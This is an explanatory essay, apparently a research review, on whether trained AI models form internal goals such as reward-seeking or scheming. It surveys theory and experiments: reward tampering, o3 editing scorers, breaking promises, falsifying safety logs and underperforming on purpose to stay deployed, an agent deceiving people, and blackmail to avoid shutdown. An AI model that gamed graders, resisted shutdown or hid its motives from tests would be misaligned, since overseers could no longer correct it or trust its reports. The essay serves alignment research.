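| As many paperclips as possible in the long run | Yes, if getting through training is the best way to make them |
| A high reward figure in the log files | Only if the agent can't edit the figure directly |

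Mallen calls an agent a *fitness-seeker* if it wants influence in deployment or something that leads to it almost directly. Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker. The paperclip agent is a *schemer*, which does well in training only because that helps it gain power later. The remaining type has several narrower motives that together earn full reward, like the agent that wants to pass tests and please readers.

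The log-file example shows that "wanting reward" is too imprecise a description of an internal goal. Training does not reinforce an agent for raising the logged number if the reward used in training stays the same. But an agent that would do this is indistinguishable from an ordinary reward-seeker as long as it can't reach the log.

Mallen also describes a "wireheader" that wants certain patterns of activity inside its own network. Training has tied these patterns to success, much as evolution tied happiness to things that helped people reproduce. This may be the most purely internal goal proposed for a trained model. The wireheader would behave like a fitness-seeker most of the time, but it would choose to enter Nozick's experience machine.

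The agent that does what the user intended is at a disadvantage because it loses points on the mistaken tests. Developers can fix the tests, or they can change the instructions, a method called *inoculation prompting*. If they tell the agent to pass every test by any means, passing the mistaken ones becomes part of doing what they asked, so the agent no longer loses reward by obeying.

A patchwork of motives may do badly on a new kind of task if none of the motives suits it. Training will then strengthen a general goal that already works on that task. Language models similarly learn general patterns because these help with more text than memorised passages do. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one motive for each might be enough.

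An AI's goals depend on more than what succeeds in training. Models don't train for long enough to reach the highest possible reward, and many never try certain ways of cheating, so training can't reinforce those behaviors. An AI that gets caught a few times using a crude trick might never try the subtle version that would have been rewarded. Mallen compares reward to evidence in a calculation that also depends on what was likely beforehand. He concedes that this model of training would be of little use if early accidents largely determine an AI's goals.

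### Goals that reach beyond the episode

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines why training might produce a schemer. The first premise of its basic argument is that performing well in training may be a good way for a model to gain power. The second is that, if so, a huge variety of long-term goals would make a model perform well, whereas the other goals that would do so are much more specific.

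A model might acquire a long-term goal before it understands that it is in training, perhaps because developers want it to plan far ahead. At that stage, training will push against the goal whenever it makes the model give up reward on the current episode. Once the model understands its situation, it can pursue reward for the sake of the goal, so training mostly stops pushing against it. Alternatively, training might turn a model that already understands its situation into a schemer, because this is the easiest way to raise its score. But training changes a model in small steps, and each step from an ordinary goal to a scheming one would have to raise the score.

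The number of possible scheming goals is, by itself, weak evidence about which goals training selects for. Suppose they outnumber the alternatives by 1,000 to 1 at first, but the extra reasoning they require reduces that ratio by 1% in each round of training. After 1,000 rounds the ratio is 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.04 to 1. If the extra reasoning is too slight to affect selection, the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals, but allows that other influences might matter far more than either.

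Scheming may also be a poor strategy. A typical schemer plays along to stop training from changing its goal, but training keeps adjusting models that play along. Those adjustments need not preserve the model's particular goal. A model that schemes for paperclips could drift into scheming for staples without losing any reward. Even if the goal survives, the model may never get enough power to make the wait worthwhile.

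Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than people, trained by ordinary methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He thought shorter tasks could reduce that chance, and so could testing and correcting the model before it understood its situation. The risk would be higher for more powerful models because they would have a better chance of escaping.

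### Why scheming might wither

Mallen is more inclined to expect fitness-seekers, for reasons he set out for Redwood Research in January 2026. Fitness-seekers and schemers both have a simple kind of goal that works in every situation. But a schemer also needs something like a rule to seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If the schemer never needs to stop seeking reward during training, training does nothing to maintain that rule. The rule may then weaken until the model seeks reward for its own sake. Similarly, someone might take a job to pay for a journey and, twenty years later, care only about the next promotion.

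This explanation is plausible for neural networks, but it needs evidence. Training that does nothing to maintain a rule may also do little to remove it, particularly if the rule uses almost no computation.

The result would not necessarily be a reward-seeker either. Mallen thinks an *influence-seeker*, which wants to go on affecting what the AI does, is about as likely. Details of the training algorithm can favour an influence-seeker. For example, some algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action. Suppose that because of this limit, any return above 2 has the same effect on training as a return of 2. A guaranteed return of 2 then strengthens the behaviour twice as much, on average, as an even chance of 10 or nothing, although the gamble has an average return of 5. Training would favour a model that took the 2, as an influence-seeker would, over one that tried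 to maximise its return.

Other fitness-seekers might want to outscore rival attempts at the same task, or to keep developers from ever seeing anything they would want to fix. These goals are much less reassuring than a simple wish for reward, but the argument from simplicity supports them too.

The argument also applies to MONA, which replaces reward for results with approval for each step. This makes models less likely to acquire goals about those results, but according to Mallen it doesn't change how strongly training favours schemers, since a schemer will do whatever earns approval.

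### Removing the models that give themselves away

A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode should be fairly easy to expose. In what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*, developers truthfully offer the AI full control of its weights and training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker that believes them will set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows they will probably retrain or replace it. An influence-seeker will refuse because it wants to remain in use, and a schemer will refuse for a similar reason.

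Discarding the models that fail can therefore make the remaining ones more dangerous on average. Suppose that, of 100 candidate models, 50 are reward-seekers, 10 are influence-seekers or schemers, and 40 have the goals their developers intended. If the test catches 90% of the reward-seekers and no other models, 55 models pass, and the share of influence-seekers and schemers rises from 10% to 18%. If only 5 of the original candidates had the intended goals and 85 were reward-seekers, that share would rise to about 43%. Whether removing the models with visible faults helps would therefore depend on how many good models the developers started with.

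Training against the test is worse than using it to reject models. A reward-seeker might learn to disbelieve the offer, which would leave its goal unchanged and make the test useless. Such training could also strengthen a model's desire to be selected by any available means. Keeping the test out of training doesn't fully solve the problem, because other changes to the training may happen to make the model better at avoiding detection.

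Mallen thinks that developers could avoid this fairly easily if they had time. But if their methods kept producing models with bad goals, careful developers would just keep finding the same problem. Developers in a race would then have to use a model they knew was misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind. He sees this as one of the main ways things could go wrong, and it could happen even after people had noticed some of the misalignment.

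### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the concern that such training rewards AI systems for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

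Christiano described a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When people got in its way, it set up a second agent to pose as a user and persuade them that the code was acceptable. This alarming behavior doesn't reveal the agent's final goal, because any agent determined enough to complete the challenge might have done the same, whether it wanted the result, the score or a chance at power later.

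*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed. According to Patel's summary of his view in an interview a few days later (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help with the next few generations of models, but no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. These figures are one expert's judgement. The warning applies even if models don't want reward for its own sake, because schemers and patchworks can also game a grader.

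### What an internal goal would need to survive

Different goals can earn the same reward as a matter of logic, but most of the other premises are empirical. Researchers can study whether a model thinks about its reward early in training, whether unused motives fade, how much scheming reduces performance, and whether complying with training protects a goal from change. Even the arrows in Mallen's graph represent how a particular company trains and selects its models, so they will differ between companies.

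Some goals that training can't separate are easier to tell apart outside it. A model that hard-codes answers to pass mistaken tests may do so to get reward, or because it believes users want it to. If developers convince it that users don't want hard-coded answers, a model that was trying to do what users want should stop, while one that was seeking reward should continue for as long as the answers bring reward.

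For an internal goal to last through further training, it would have to refer to the reward that training actually uses, not to a figure in a log. It would have to lead to as much reward as competing goals on unfamiliar tasks. It would also have to keep guiding the model after training, when there may be no reward. Developers could address this last problem by continuing to train the model while people use it. Otherwise, whether the goal keeps guiding the model depends largely on how the model treats the possibility that it is still in training.

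Mallen distinguishes models that always act as if they are in training from models that weight reward by how likely they think it is that they are in training. Suppose a model of the second kind gives reward a weight of 95 and long-term power a weight of 5. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is in training, the effective weight of reward falls to 0.95, and power becomes the stronger motive. Training penalises a model that puts less effort into earning reward because it wrongly believes training is over. But this has little effect if the model is never as sure during training that training is over as it will be once training has ended.

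Reflection also threatens a reward-seeking goal. A model that reconsiders its goals may find that "reward" means little once it controls the whole reward process. Its long-term motives, however weak, give it a reason to influence what it will want in future, while a desire for reward in the present episode does not. The short horizon that makes a reward-seeker less dangerous therefore also gives it no reason to preserve its desire for reward. Developers who wanted to keep that goal would have to maintain it themselves and stop training away every sign of reward-seeking.

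## What experiments on trained models show

Researchers can tell some goals apart by putting a trained system in a situation its training never covered. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with small neural networks that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the networks still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

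An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so success rates can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even that small difference may exist only because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues' agents had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with a place. This mismatch would be unlikely in an agent that chose its moves to get the reward its critic predicted. The agents had learned a tendency to go somewhere in the game, which is closer to a goal about the world than to one about their own states.

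More varied training helped a good deal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But in a maze where agents looked for cheese, they kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had varied over quite a large area. Designers also have to know which things occur together in training and need to be separated. No arrangement of coins could separate wanting the coin from wanting the reward for it, because getting the coin always brings the reward.

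### Models that can set their own score

Wireheading experiments need a system that can affect its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models to do simple sums, judge whether film reviews were positive and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

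When its own grades set the reward, Llama-3.1-8B soon gave its summaries about 0.95, but their measured quality was about 0.05. With outside grading, quality was about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the gap was ordinary overconfidence. For film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the sums right.

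This is wireheading behaviour, but it doesn't show that the models had reward as a goal. Writing down a grade was one of their actions, and the training algorithm reinforced any action that came before a high reward. Once the reward depended only on the grade, nothing in the training favoured good summaries. A model with no knowledge that it was in training would have changed in the same way.

In an earlier experiment, models had to generalise further from their training. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. Neither retraining them on honest behaviour nor training them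 to be harmless eliminated this.

A general tendency to seek reward would explain why practice at one exploit led the models to use a very different one. But the models tampered in fewer than 1% of the test cases. A model whose overriding goal was reward, and which recognized the opportunity, should have tampered nearly every time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this tendency can arise than that it controlled these models' behavior. The series of exploitable tasks was also artificial, so ordinary training might not have the same effect.

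### Old grid worlds, new players

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid worlds from 2017 into text and had language models play them. Some of the worlds have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designers wanted. In one, the agent should water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes every plant look watered, much like a delusion box. GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 13.26 there and a hidden reward of 3.41. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile that gave reward instead of going round the track.

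The prompts explained neither the task nor the reward, so a low hidden score may reflect confusion as much as any interest in reward. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps of the boat race, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. Confusion can also make a model look well behaved. Another model did very well in a world that tests whether agents resist shutdown only because it mistook the shutdown tile for something to collect and walked into it.

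Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In the boat race, the two largest settled into the same back-and-forth loop, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden one near 0. Completing laps would have earned barely more, since the one untrained model that did so had an observed reward of about 24, but the trained models never tried it. In another world, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the model from settling on an unsafe shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence, which leads them to a strategy that earns reward before they have found a better one. The models seem to be repeating what has worked more than searching for the highest reward.

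### Cheating when no reward is at stake

Larger models cheat in ways that they can recognise as cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes altered the code that scored its work on difficult programming and research tasks, or found the answer that the scorer had stored. METR, which evaluates AI models, detected this in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and in about 30% on another, where o3 could read the whole scoring program.

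On some tasks o3 reliably judged that its shortcut was what the user wanted, but on many others it recognized that it wasn't. When METR asked ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no every time. Prompts meant to discourage cheating didn't help much. On one task, o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when asked to use methods the designer probably intended, according to METR's figure in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). That difference of three runs could easily be chance. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. A separate set of small tests, *quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms*, found o3 the most prone to cheating of the models it compared.

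People who took METR's tests could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one case where a person had cheated in a similar way. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. It may have learned to cheat in training and then cheated on tasks that looked similar. It may aim for a high score on any task that is scored. Or it may act as if every task could be part of its training. The results rule out a misunderstanding in the cases where o3 admitted that it was going against the user's wishes, but they don't favour any one of these explanations.

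Habits of this kind can be very specific. MIRI recounts how an OpenAI reward model, a program that scores answers during training, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and developers trained new models on those models' answers, until several models kept bringing up creatures. A model can have this habit without reasoning about reward, and a model that learned it from another model's answers may never have been rewarded for it.

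### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model seeks reward, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about what earns reward change, whereas a habit should mostly persist. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of a model on invented documents. For example, one copy might learn from thousands of memos, articles and transcripts that an automated grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer double ones, while a second copy would learn the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and users preferred, not how AI models behaved. If the first copy then used single quotation marks more often than the second, it was favouring the grader's preferences over the users'.

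The grader's and users' preferences have to conflict, because a model that follows the grader's preference while thinking users share it may just be trying to help users. In early trials, the researchers taught models what only one party wanted, and the models sometimes inferred that the other parties wanted it too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of the four sets of tasks it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers had reason to think that the training had worked least well on this version, but the method may also overstate how much some models favour graders.

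They then applied it to four copies of a model that OpenAI saved while training o3, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which served as a control. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

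| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke promises 87% of the time with one belief and 9% with the other, which a fixed habit of breaking promises would not explain. This gap is better evidence of a desire for the grader's approval than any amount of cheating would be. A similar gap appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

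Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points and 2. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so learning to cheat seems to have made at least one of the models sensitive to graders in a much broader way.

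The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. For instance, both early copies broke fewer promises than the same model did before training on any documents, perhaps because so much of the text was about honesty. The method also took a lot of adjustment to get working, so if a new model showed no effect, the documents might just not have worked.

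It also can't show why a model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Only the first would be an internal goal.

### Honest tests

Mallen's honest tests, which truthfully offer a model control of its own reward inside an isolated container, are meant to help with this. Combined with a change in beliefs about the grader, they would ideally separate four kinds of model:

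| What drives the model | If it learns that the grader rewards something new | If developers honestly offer it control of its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Habits that once earned reward | Mostly carries on as before | Has no particular reason to use the offer |
| Reward on the current episode | Switches to the new behaviour | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Long-term power, with reward as a means | Switches while this seems useful | Declines, to avoid exposure |
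| What users and developers want | Switches only if it thinks they want this too | Declines, unless it thinks they want it to accept |

A refusal is hard to interpret because both schemers and well-behaved models could refuse. A reward-seeker might also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer. It can't know that the developers won't interrupt it as soon as it tries to take the reward, then train it not to do so again. Mallen suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to be trusting, but Redwood Research concedes that neither may work. A model that has survived all of its training by seeking reward may also see an offer that leads to its replacement as a loophole, and turn it down as an influence-seeker would.

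Acceptance is also inconclusive, even in an honest test, because it can reveal a model's strongest motive without revealing the one that matters most later. A model that mostly wants immediate reward but has a weak desire for long-term power would probably still accept, because a large and certain reward would outweigh that desire. Yet the same desire could lead it to undermine its developers when it would lose little reward by doing so.

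*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple experiment on the o3 training run that comes close to a fair test. The instructions asked for one kind of number, odd or even, while a hint in the prompt indicated that the other kind would earn reward. A copy of the model from late in training followed the hint more often than an early copy or the released version of o3. It didn't follow hints labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just following any conspicuous hint. It sometimes followed the reward hint even after a warning that this would count as misaligned, or that a person would read its reasoning. In some cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

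One commenter thought that only something close to a reward-seeker would do this, since a schemer or an influence-seeker would be foolish to reveal itself over a number. The experiment's author disagreed, because the model had not yet had any safety training and so might not have seen anything to lose. It could also have reasoned, probably correctly, that nobody would carry out an expensive retraining because of a toy problem. Its reasoning was so long and tangled that the author concluded "we can't tell what it is". The commenter is right that the behaviour fits a reward-seeker best, but a schemer would decline only if it expected to lose something by being exposed.

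### Models that recognise a test

The o3 training run also made the model more likely to talk about tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of alignment tests in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of its training included no alignment tasks. The model also began to reason more about graders, hidden checks and monitoring in general. In at least one test, this happened without its reasoning getting longer.

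Such reasoning makes good behaviour hard to interpret. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward this. In another, a model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. A simple test would classify neither model as reward-seeking, although the first was seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore implanted beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. They warn that more capable models might notice the implanted beliefs and hide their real preferences.

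Bad behaviour also becomes ambiguous. A model can correctly recognize that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including a harmful one. Its misconduct would then result from a mistake about what the grader rewards, and not necessarily from a wish to do harm.

In a test where the model could falsify safety logs, it did so in 95.2% of samples late in the o3 training run, but in only 0.7% in the released version, after safety training. Visible reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing its other reasons down, and OpenAI was still working on how to tell the difference. In a test built around an impossible coding task, the same kind of reasoning barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

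Models can also be aware of graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* objects to treating such reasoning as a special category. It argues that every prompt comes from some real process, and any capable model will consider what that process might be. This is a fair point about awareness alone, because a model can recognise a test without trying to please the tester. But it doesn't explain why the late o3 model was much more willing to break a promise when it thought the grader would approve.

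Uuk and colleagues rated the quality of evidence from 19 studies on models released up to mid-2025. They judged it "weakly plausible" that models engage in reward hacking, a label for the strength of the evidence, not a probability. They rated situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about its own circumstances, "weakly implausible", partly because models might recognise well-known tests from memory. The o3 results, which came after the studies they rated, are evidence for situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues also found that no study did well on whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Results that generalise are harder to get when models are aware of testing, because a model may behave differently if a situation looks artificial.

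### Preparing for later words

There is less evidence about how far ahead a model's goals reach. Language models are first trained to predict the next token of existing text, but their computations can also help predict later tokens. When a model processes one token, it stores intermediate results that it can use for later ones. During training, an error on a later token can therefore change how the model processes earlier tokens, including in ways that don't help predict the next token.

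*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compared ordinary training with a version in which errors on later tokens could not shape the model's computation at earlier ones. On an artificial task, ordinary models clearly did extra computation at earlier tokens for use at later ones. On natural language, the results mostly suggested that the computation that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones, though computation done specifically for later tokens increased with model size.

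Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had already activated internal features for words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme.

A model whose only goal was to predict the next token would still need to work out where a line of verse was going, because poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind. Planning a rhyme therefore doesn't show that the model's goal extends to the end of the line. A model with a longer goal might pick a less likely word now to make later words easier to predict. Training on existing text doesn't reward this, because the later words are already fixed. But it also does little to remove a concern for later words if that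 concern never affects the present prediction. The reinforcement learning that follows usually rewards a whole answer or task, which favors choosing early tokens that serve later ones.

One result suggests that o3 was concerned with more than the task itself. In a test without any assigned goal, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment. The released version deliberately did badly in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% before the later stages of training. OpenAI thinks the model did so at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or abilities. A model whose only goal was a high score on the current questions would have had no reason to do badly. But o3 often reasoned about graders in this test, so it may have underperformed because it thought the scenario called for it.

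### Whether the scope of a goal carries over

Even if training gave a model a suitably limited goal, the limit would have to hold in situations unlike those in training. Experiments on ethical behaviour give some idea of how hard this is. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem seen in models from several companies, which sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

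Training on cases much like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. It worked better to train the model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas, where the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. This cut the model's own misconduct in the test to about zero, even though advising someone else is quite different from facing a shutdown oneself. Kutasov and colleagues also got improvements from documents about the principles Claude should follow and from stories about AIs that behave well.

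So values can carry over to new situations, and how well they do depends on what the training teaches and perhaps on how aware the model is of its graders. In an earlier experiment that Højmark and colleagues describe, alignment training carried over significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They suggest that such training may teach a model only what earns reward in particular settings, without changing its goals.

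Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) as evidence that rewarding models for overt cheating makes them misbehave in situations unrelated to the original tasks. Inoculation prompting reduces the effect but doesn't always remove it. When OpenAI ran some of the same tests on the o3 training run, it found no misaligned answers. Successful cheating had been very rare in that part of o3's training, which may explain the difference, but the result still means that a model can become preoccupied with graders without becoming hostile in general.

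None of these experiments trained a model to have a goal limited to the current episode and then gave it a much longer episode. MONA came closest. It showed that rewarding steps separately can prevent certain multi-step cheats, but it didn't show that the resulting model has a short-term goal. The CoinRun results suggest that training could produce the wrong goal. If training episodes always end when the task does, "get a high score before the episode ends" and "get a high score, however long it takes" lead to the same behaviour, just as "reach the coin" and "run to the right" did. Developers could try varying the length of episodes, as Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the coin. They would then need a test that the model couldn't recognise as one, in which waiting past the end of the episode would earn a higher score.
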